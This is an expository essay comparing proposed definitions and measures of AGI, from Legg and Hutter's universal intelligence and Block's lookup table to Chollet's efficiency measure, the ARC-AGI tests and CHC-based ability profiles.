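Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since what counts as optimal depends on the reference machine. This refutes the 2007 paper's claim that universal intelligence involves no subjective criteria. It doesn't show that two ordinary reference machines would give real systems very different scores, because the proofs use machines contrived for the purpose, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural.

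Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would let us allow only natural machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. We could also require short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that this requirement might not exclude the dogmatic machine. In the 99% example, that machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy of doing nothing takes very little space.

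There is some evidence that simple reference machines give reasonable results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness describe a practical test that uses random programs, generated on a simple reference machine, as environments. The results made sense and stayed much the same after minor changes to the machine, though Legg and Veness count this as one data point.

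Another proposal is to make the agent explore more, so that it eventually tests the threat. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that does this, and its average reward approaches the optimum for any reference machine. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be disastrous. More importantly, although exploring more improves the agent, the measure still depends just as much on the choice of reference machine.

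The most promising reply for defining AGI is to give more weight to tasks that people care about, an option that Genewein and colleagues mention. AGI is supposed to have roughly human breadth, so it is reasonable to use human interests to decide which environments matter. But someone then has to choose the tasks and their weights, which the universal measure was supposed to avoid. Bennett questions whether software can be intelligent apart from its hardware, which raises a similar problem about the machine that interprets a program.

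### Whether a program can be fully general

The No Free Lunch theorem, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses against the idea of true generality, assumes that every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose a string of four binary digits begins 000 and we have to predict the last digit. The string must be 0000 or 0001, and if these are equally likely, no method can beat a coin toss. The same is true whatever the first three digits are, so under this assumption past observations never help us predict future ones.

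Similar results hold for search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) explains that if all landscapes were equally likely, a program that always climbed uphill would take as long, on average, to find the highest point as one that always went downhill.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight every environment equally. That is correct, but a critic could ask whether the real world favours simplicity as their weights do. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that it does. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, while real datasets compress a great deal. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks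 designed for photographs. The networks still found patterns that carried over to new examples. One learning method can therefore work in fields its designers didn't have in mind, at least when those fields share enough structure.

Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods do better than others under the universal weights, which favor simplicity, but that no computable method finds the highest point much faster than random search on average. A short program can describe a landscape that is flat except for one spike, and the flat part contains no clue to where the spike is. Search methods that work well in practice presumably rely on regularities other than simplicity in real problems.

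Succeeding in every environment is impossible for a much simpler reason. One environment could give full reward forever if the agent's first action is "left" and nothing otherwise, while another does the same for "right", so no agent can do well in both. At best, a program can be general in the sense of earning a high average reward across environments. That average depends on how the environments are weighted, so whether a program counts as general again depends on the choice of reference machine.

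### Whether the measure gives a threshold for AGI

Universal intelligence is a continuous scale, and its formula sets no threshold for AGI. Genewein and colleagues consider a precise threshold unnecessary for discussing how AI might progress beyond AGI. When they need a description of AGI, they base it on human ability rather than the formula, describing a system with about median human ability on most cognitive tasks.

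We might set the threshold at a typical person's score, but nobody knows what that is. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether people would score any higher than some machine learning algorithms. The score depends mostly on very simple environments, where a person's knowledge of language, tools and other people would be little use. If a modest learning program did outscore humans, it would count as AGI even though it couldn't do most of what people mean by the term.

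A single threshold also does not separate generality from level of performance. In the example with three environments, a threshold of 0.45 on the first machine would include the specialist and exclude the generalist. Deep Blue gets a low score because chess is complex, but a program that excelled at a few very simple environments might get a high score. We could require a minimum performance in each of many environments, but we would then have to list the environments and set a minimum for each.

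These problems matter most if a contract depends on the definition. An adjudicator can't compute Υ, so the parties would in effect have to write their own test, agreeing in advance on a reference machine, a way of sampling environments and a passing score. The measure is more useful as a guide for research, because it explains why a chess computer is narrow and why learning helps an agent in unfamiliar environments.

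### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a similar definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", in 2008. Optimization means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky measures it by finding the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, then counting how many times the full set must be halved to reach that fraction. For example, a driver with ten deliveries can make them in 3,628,800 different orders. If only one order is the quickest, finding it takes about 22 halvings, or 22 bits of optimization.

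"Cross-domain" excludes animals that are skilled at only one job. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can learn to build both. "Efficient" means that we also consider the time, computing power and other resources the agent used. Evolution is a powerful optimizer that produced eyes and wings, but it took millions of years and countless deaths, so it is not very intelligent by this definition.

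Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Yudkowsky's definition, however, better explains why Block's table seems unintelligent, since the table uses an enormous amount of storage to do what a brain does with very little. Legg and Hutter's choice seems better for deciding whether a system is an AGI. An AGI that needed a data centre would be expensive to run, but it could still do everything a cheaper one could. Their measure does reward efficient use of experience, because an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward while it is learning. François Chollet's later measure focuses on this kind of efficiency.

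Yudkowsky's definition still has the problem of weights. The number of bits depends on which outcomes we count as possible, and it would rise if the driver could also choose between several roads. The term "cross-domain" also leaves open which domains matter, how to compare success in one with failure in another, and how many domains a system must handle to count as an AGI.

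## Defining the program by how efficiently it learns

Legg and Hutter would count a big enough lookup table as intelligent if it scored well, but Ned Block argued that such a table would not be intelligent. If he is right, a definition of AGI can't depend only on which skills a program has. One alternative is to define AGI by how well the program learns new skills.

### Block's lookup table

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981, starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

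- The judge types a sentence.
- The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
- The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
- They continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

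Nobody could build the full machine. Block considers an estimate that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold even for machines nobody could build. This is fair if the definition is meant to capture the concept of intelligence, but it matters less to a court or a laboratory, which will never have to judge such a machine. However, small versions are easy to build. A program that passes a 500-question exam because its makers stored the 500 answers works the same way, and a definition that lists skills and tests them with known questions would count it as skilled.

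*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a performance definition could exclude the machine. But the judge would have to find something wrong with the conversation, and Block stipulates that every reply is sensible.

Testing whether the machine can learn wouldn't exclude it either. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules and starts to play. The list includes conversations in which somebody explains that game and the other person plays it well, so the machine would seem to learn it. To exclude the machine, a definition has to account for what the programmers had already put into the machine.

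Block also considers requiring that the machine avoid an exponential explosion, in which each extra sentence multiplies the resources it needs. He replies that this concedes his point, since the requirement is a condition on inner processing. The requirement is also hard to state correctly. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cut-down table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may also only postpone it.

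### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, who wrote the introduction to AGI theory with Goertzel, includes scarce resources in the definition itself. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A nurse on her first night in an unfamiliar hospital meets all of its conditions:

- **Adaptation.** She uses her past experience to change how she pursues her goals, although the future may not resemble the past. If two patients react badly to a drug, she watches the third more closely.
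- **Insufficient knowledge.** She faces problems for which she has no guaranteed method, and new information may contradict what she believes.
- **Insufficient resources.** Her memory and attention are limited, and new tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines of their own. She can't consider every possibility before she acts.

A pocket calculator doesn't meet these conditions, because it has a complete method for everything it does. Block's machine doesn't either, since its makers supplied every answer and enough storage to hold them all. AIXI learns, but it needs unlimited computation.

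Wang has also built a program on this principle, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes how NARS draws conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and refines them as new inputs arrive. For example, such a program might conclude from a few cases that birds fly, then become less confident in that conclusion after learning about penguins.

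One objection to Wang's definition is that it requires resources to be insufficient. If an engineer gave an intelligent system enough memory and speed for every task, it would be odd to say that the system had stopped being intelligent. A defender of Wang can answer that the definition concerns a capacity, which the system would still have if resources became scarce again, and that no finite machine has enough resources for every task the world might present. This answer works, but it means that every real system in an open-ended environment operates under Wang's conditions, so the intelligent ones differ from the rest in how well they adapt.

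The definition also seems too broad, because bacteria and immune systems adapt with limited resources. Wang's defenders can accept that these are intelligent to some degree, but then AGI also requires a threshold of adaptability. Bennett starts from Wang's definition and sets the threshold at adapting at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan and carry out useful experiments. This standard is demanding, since most people are not scientists. It also leaves open how to compare two systems that both adapt, which requires a measure of how much each gains from what it is given.

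### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then at Google, proposed such a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a program skill at any one task by building in the knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good response to each, and handle a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored. It resembles Block's machine, except that its table of responses comes from data.

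OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows the problem. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. For example, a method that learns board games is an intelligent system, and the chess player it produces is a skill program. On this view, the chess player is not itself intelligent, and an AGI is a program that produces other programs.

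The main terms are:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks that count, with a value for each.
- **Skill** is how well the skill program does, on average, in test situations once training is over.
- **Priors** are the share of a good solution that is already in the system at the start. Suppose the shortest program that does the task well is 1,000 bits long. If someone who could copy from the initial system would need to write only 800 of those bits, the priors are 0.2.
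- **Experience** is the relevant information that training offers and the learner doesn't yet have, added up over all the steps of training and divided by the same 1,000 bits.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write given both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training examples. It is zero if repeating what worked in training is enough.

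Each task then contributes roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the final score is the average over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two programs learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones equally well, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. For simplicity, let value and skill be 1, priors 0.2 and generalization difficulty 0.5 for both, and let the solution be 1,000 bits long. If the fast learner receives 60 bits of useful new information per example, it receives 600 bits in total. Dividing by the solution's length gives an experience of 0.6, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625. If the slow learner receives an average of 6 bits per example, it receives 60,000 bits in total, so its experience is 60 and its score is 0.5/60.2, or about 0.008. The slow learner's total can exceed the solution's length because the same information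 counts again each time it is received until the learner absorbs it.

The fast learner used a thousandth as many examples but scores only about 75 times higher, because Chollet measures experience by information rather than by the number of examples. If 9,990 of the slow learner's photographs had been too blurred to be useful, they would not have counted as experience, and the two programs might have tied. The result also depends on what the programs contained at the start. If the developers had stored a mushroom guide in the fast learner, its priors would be higher and its generalization difficulty lower. If a program has a complete solution built in, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the program performs, which is why Block's machine scores about zero.

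Two programs that behave identically can thus get different scores, so this isn't purely a performance definition. It isn't quite a mechanism definition either, because any efficient way of learning qualifies. An assessor needs to know what the developers put into the system as well as what it does.

The lengths in the formula are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute them in general, and they depend on the choice of reference machine. Bennett objects that this dependence makes the measure highly subjective, as it does Legg and Hutter's. It should usually affect this measure less than theirs, because the lengths enter as fractions and not as exponents, though small differences can add up over a long training run. Chollet accepts that the choice of scope is subjective too. He thinks human tasks are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present, and he rejects the goal of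 intelligence that is general in an absolute sense.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable, because a doctor who learned slowly but became a superb diagnostician after thirty years is intelligent in one ordinary sense of the word. Efficiency matters more when a problem is new and there are few cases to learn from.

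### The ARC-AGI tests

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that gives everyone very little experience and is meant to keep special knowledge from helping. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. They require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the expectation that objects don't suddenly vanish. Humans seem to have this knowledge from birth and largely share it with other animals.

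A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and their competitions. The winning program in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5%, partly by continuing to train the model during the test. By the end of 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 90%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

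ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored about 3% that April, compared with 60% for the average person. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%. Push to Talk notes that the best commercial models were approaching 90% by the time the third test came out.

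ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To keep the games varied, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

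The score for each level compares the number of actions that the AI took with the number that a middling human player needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. The test caps the credit for beating the human figure. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the test measures how much a system needs to interact with the game, not how much computation it uses. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level, so an ordinary person might not be able to finish them all.

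Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls scandalous. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a basic harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI systems could finish the games.

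Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, however. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus small bonuses. Systems with little computing power still do much worse than Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where entrants get one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection.

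ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Much of what people learn to do isn't like that. A poor score is therefore better evidence against AGI than a good score is for it, since a system fails the definition if people acquire even one skill more efficiently than it does.

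ARC Prize can change its tests without being inconsistent if each test only samples from the skills that people can acquire. Critics could still complain that it keeps changing the standard, and the foundation itself calls the gap between AI and humans a moving target. The definition also doesn't specify how many samples would be enough, so it would be hard to use in a contract.

### Whether training buys the score

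A system might score highly because it trained on similar problems, not because it learns efficiently. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that every benchmark score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A model that has seen the answers isn't intelligent for knowing them, just as an adult isn't unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject she has never encountered. Outsiders can't separate capacity from exposure because developers don't publish their training data.

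The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training of this kind inflated scores on its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented a puzzle as a grid of numbers and mentioned neither the test nor the colours, yet the model described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles. This is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

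ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because 110 of its 135 games are private and differ deliberately from the public ones. Hiding the games prevents developers from storing the solutions, but not from training a model on thousands of games they made themselves. People can also supply strategies through the harness. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

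Whether such training undermines a score depends on what it changed in the model. If the model learned a set of game types and recognised the hidden games as variations on them, its priors were high and the games were easier for it than they looked. If it became better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, it does learn more efficiently and should get credit for that, just as people get credit for abilities they developed at school. One way to tell would be to test the model on something quite unlike a grid game, such as an unfamiliar laboratory instrument, and count how many attempts it needs.

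### Whether evolution counts as training

Natural selection shaped human brains over hundreds of millions of years, which is a kind of training before birth. If a model's pre-training counts against it, perhaps evolution should count against humans. Chollet agrees that evolution gave humans priors but thinks they contain little information. Natural selection can pass on only what affected survival and stayed true for a very long time, which is why humans share most of their Core Knowledge with other primates. He restricted the test to Core Knowledge so that people and machines could start from similar priors.

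His formula counts the useful information in the system at the start, but not the number of animals that lived and died as that information evolved. The same rule applies to a model, so the resources used to train it don't matter in themselves.

It is hard to decide where to start measuring. Pre-training counts as priors if we start with the trained model, and as experience if we start with the untrained network. Priors can never exceed 1, but experience has no upper limit and came to 60 for the slow mushroom learner. The same model could therefore look like a fast learner or an extremely slow one. The choice also affects how we measure people, since the adults who tested ARC-AGI-3 had decades of practice at seeing and handling objects, and many had presumably played video games.

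Chollet would deduct only knowledge, not innate strategies for learning, such as the assumption that events have causes, because those strategies are part of the intelligence we want to measure. He admits that the boundary between the two is partly subjective. Pre-training could plausibly give a model both, and the formula has no separate terms for them. Critics who discount Astra's score because of its training assume that the training mostly provided knowledge, while those who accept the score as a measure of intelligence assume that the training mostly improved the model's ability to learn.

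The right starting point depends on what we want to find out. To compare ways of producing intelligence, we should start with an untrained network and a newborn child, and include everything each has to learn afterwards. To decide whether a particular program is an AGI, it makes more sense to start with the trained program and an adult, because we are judging the trained program. The training data still matters, since a task tests the program's ability to learn only if it didn't already learn the solution in training.

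## Defining the program by human mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting human mental abilities into kinds and writing tests for each. A program that matched people on every kind of ability would have roughly human breadth, and nobody would need to choose a reference machine or estimate how much knowledge the program had before training. But such a definition still has to specify which abilities count, how to combine the test results, and which humans to compare the program with.

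### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort systems into a grid. One axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, which has six levels:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None (for example, calculator software) |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
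| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the required level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It can be much better or worse at the rest. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". They think "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, best fits what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

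The Competent level may require more breadth than any human has. The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so the grid compares a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system at the 50th percentile for drafting contracts, reading X-rays and translating Finnish would be as good as a middling lawyer, radiologist and translator, and hardly anyone is all three. The standard would be much lower if the tasks were all things most adults can do, such as following a film or planning a holiday.

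Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without such a list. "Most" is also vague, since a system could fail two-fifths of the tasks and still qualify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think generality has degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels and put mastery of the majority of human cognitive domains at only the fourth.

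### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of these abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow.

Psychologists arrived at CHC theory by giving many different tests to many people and finding which tests the same people did well on. For example, people who are good at one kind of puzzle with unfamiliar shapes tend to be good at others, so the theory groups these puzzles under a broad ability called fluid reasoning. The theory has three layers: dozens of narrow abilities, a smaller number of broad ones, and a single general factor at the top. One standard list has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks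 and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten machine abilities out of the rest.

Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. The table gives a typical task for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
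| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
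| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it provided no official score for any model released that year. Other people could score newer models, because the definition is a list of tasks and not a fixed set of questions. But they would have to grade many of the answers by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

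GPT-5 got half of its points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which developers can improve with huge amounts of text. It got none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that products hide such gaps through "capability contortions". For instance, the software around a model can give it a company's entire codebase every time, so that the model doesn't need to remember the code, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. They say these workarounds become expensive and eventually fail on work lasting days or weeks. Whether an AGI needs lasting memory of its own is a separate question.

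*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with naming its reference group precisely, and agrees that the models tested in 2025 don't satisfy it. It also finds the definition ambiguous, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system has to use its abilities on its own initiative or only when asked. The tasks they list are mostly requests, so a system that never started anything on its own could apparently score 100.

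### Combining an uneven profile

GPT-5's abilities are uneven, as is generally true of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that general-purpose systems do well on many well-defined tasks, but that simple errors can derail them in longer projects, and that this unevenness makes them hard to assess with a single number.

The ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%, lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90% but forget each day's work by the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

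The geometric mean is much less forgiving. To find it, we multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. Raising GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 3 would increase its arithmetic mean only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

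Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between the two by using a family of averages that contains both:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

The s's are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

- When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average.
- When p is ½, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result, which gives GPT-5 about 49%.
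- As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean.
- When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more.
- As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

Fourati plots the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve. This comes to 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using a slightly earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's average was 58%. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get about 38% instead of 90%.

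The formula doesn't work with zeros when p is negative, so Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number. Fourati therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is zero. Replacing zeros with one in a million gives 16%, but using one in a thousand would give about 31%. The overall score depends less on this choice because it averages over the whole curve.

Fourati's main argument for the stricter measure is that mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory, so a very weak ability limits the rest. This is plausible. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%. That is poor evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't necessarily comparable.

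A bigger problem is that the stricter averages depend heavily on how we divide up abilities. The standard CHC list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two. If we recombine the two and give GPT-5 the average of its scores, which is 2 out of 10, its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%, and its ordinary average over the nine abilities is 61%. Finer divisions lower the score. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, working out a card-sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati uses a weighted geometric mean within that ability, the score drops from 70% to 19%.

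The stricter averages also give the wrong answer about some people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child, but she earned a college degree and wrote several books. Her scores for visual and auditory processing would have been zero, so her geometric mean would have been zero too. Fourati writes that an AI which fails completely in memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average. This seems too strong, at least for perception, because Keller compensated through touch, which the ten abilities leave out. Somebody who could form no new memories would find it much harder to compensate. A formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't reflect this difference.

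The weights are also a choice. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also builds a generality score from CHC theory, but it divides the weight equally between two large categories. It also counts sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that human thinking depends on perception and action, so a program without a body can't get full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure mental rather than physical ability.

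### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but draw more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once.

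The two lists cover much of the same ground but divide it differently:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts | A separate ability, worth 10% | Part of memory |
| Reading | Part of reading and writing | Part of perception |
| Remembering new things | Long-term memory storage, worth 10% | Divided between learning and memory |
| Planning | 1%, within on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
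| Understanding what others think | 2%, within on-the-spot reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | No separate share | Metacognition |
| Seeing and hearing | Two abilities, worth 10% each | Part of perception |
| Speed | A separate ability, worth 10% | Not a faculty |

Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This fits the idea of AGI as a program, which excludes the hardware. They still want evaluators to measure speed for every faculty. Speed can matter in practice, for example when a self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian in time to stop.

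Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, varied in format and difficulty, and checked by an independent third party.
2. A large group of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The group should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to finishing high school in the US.
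3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

The comparison with real people is an improvement. GPT-5 scores 4 out of 10 for visual processing, but we can't tell from that number alone how many adults would do better. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons of this kind.

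They don't combine the ten percentages into a total. In effect, whether a system has human breadth depends on its weakest faculty, so a very high score in mathematics can't make up for an inability to learn. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten should do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

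The aggregation problem also occurs within each faculty. Evaluators need an overall score for memory, and Burnell and colleagues say the simplest method is to combine the results of all the memory tasks. Memory includes both knowledge of facts and recollection of events, so a model that knew far more facts than any human but forgot every conversation could still get a respectable score. Combining the results would also hide the zero in GPT-5's row.

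Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because many of the tests didn't exist yet. In March 2026, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps. They also advise testing whole systems, including their tools, rather than models alone.

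### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats them. Most adults manage about seven. The result indicates how much a person can hold in mind, which affects how well they reason. A chatbot can repeat hundreds of digits, but only because the list is still there in its text, so its score is much weaker evidence of how well it reasons. In its published scores, GPT-4 similarly got full marks for working memory with text but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

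*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates several uses of a CHC-based score: describing how a system did on certain tasks, measuring an underlying ability, predicting how the system will do elsewhere, and guiding a decision. Each use needs its own evidence. Comparing models from different developers also requires evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each model. Getting the same score every time shows only that the score is stable. By this standard, GPT-5's 57% is a reasonable description of its performance on the tested tasks, but more evidence is needed to treat it as a measure of ability.

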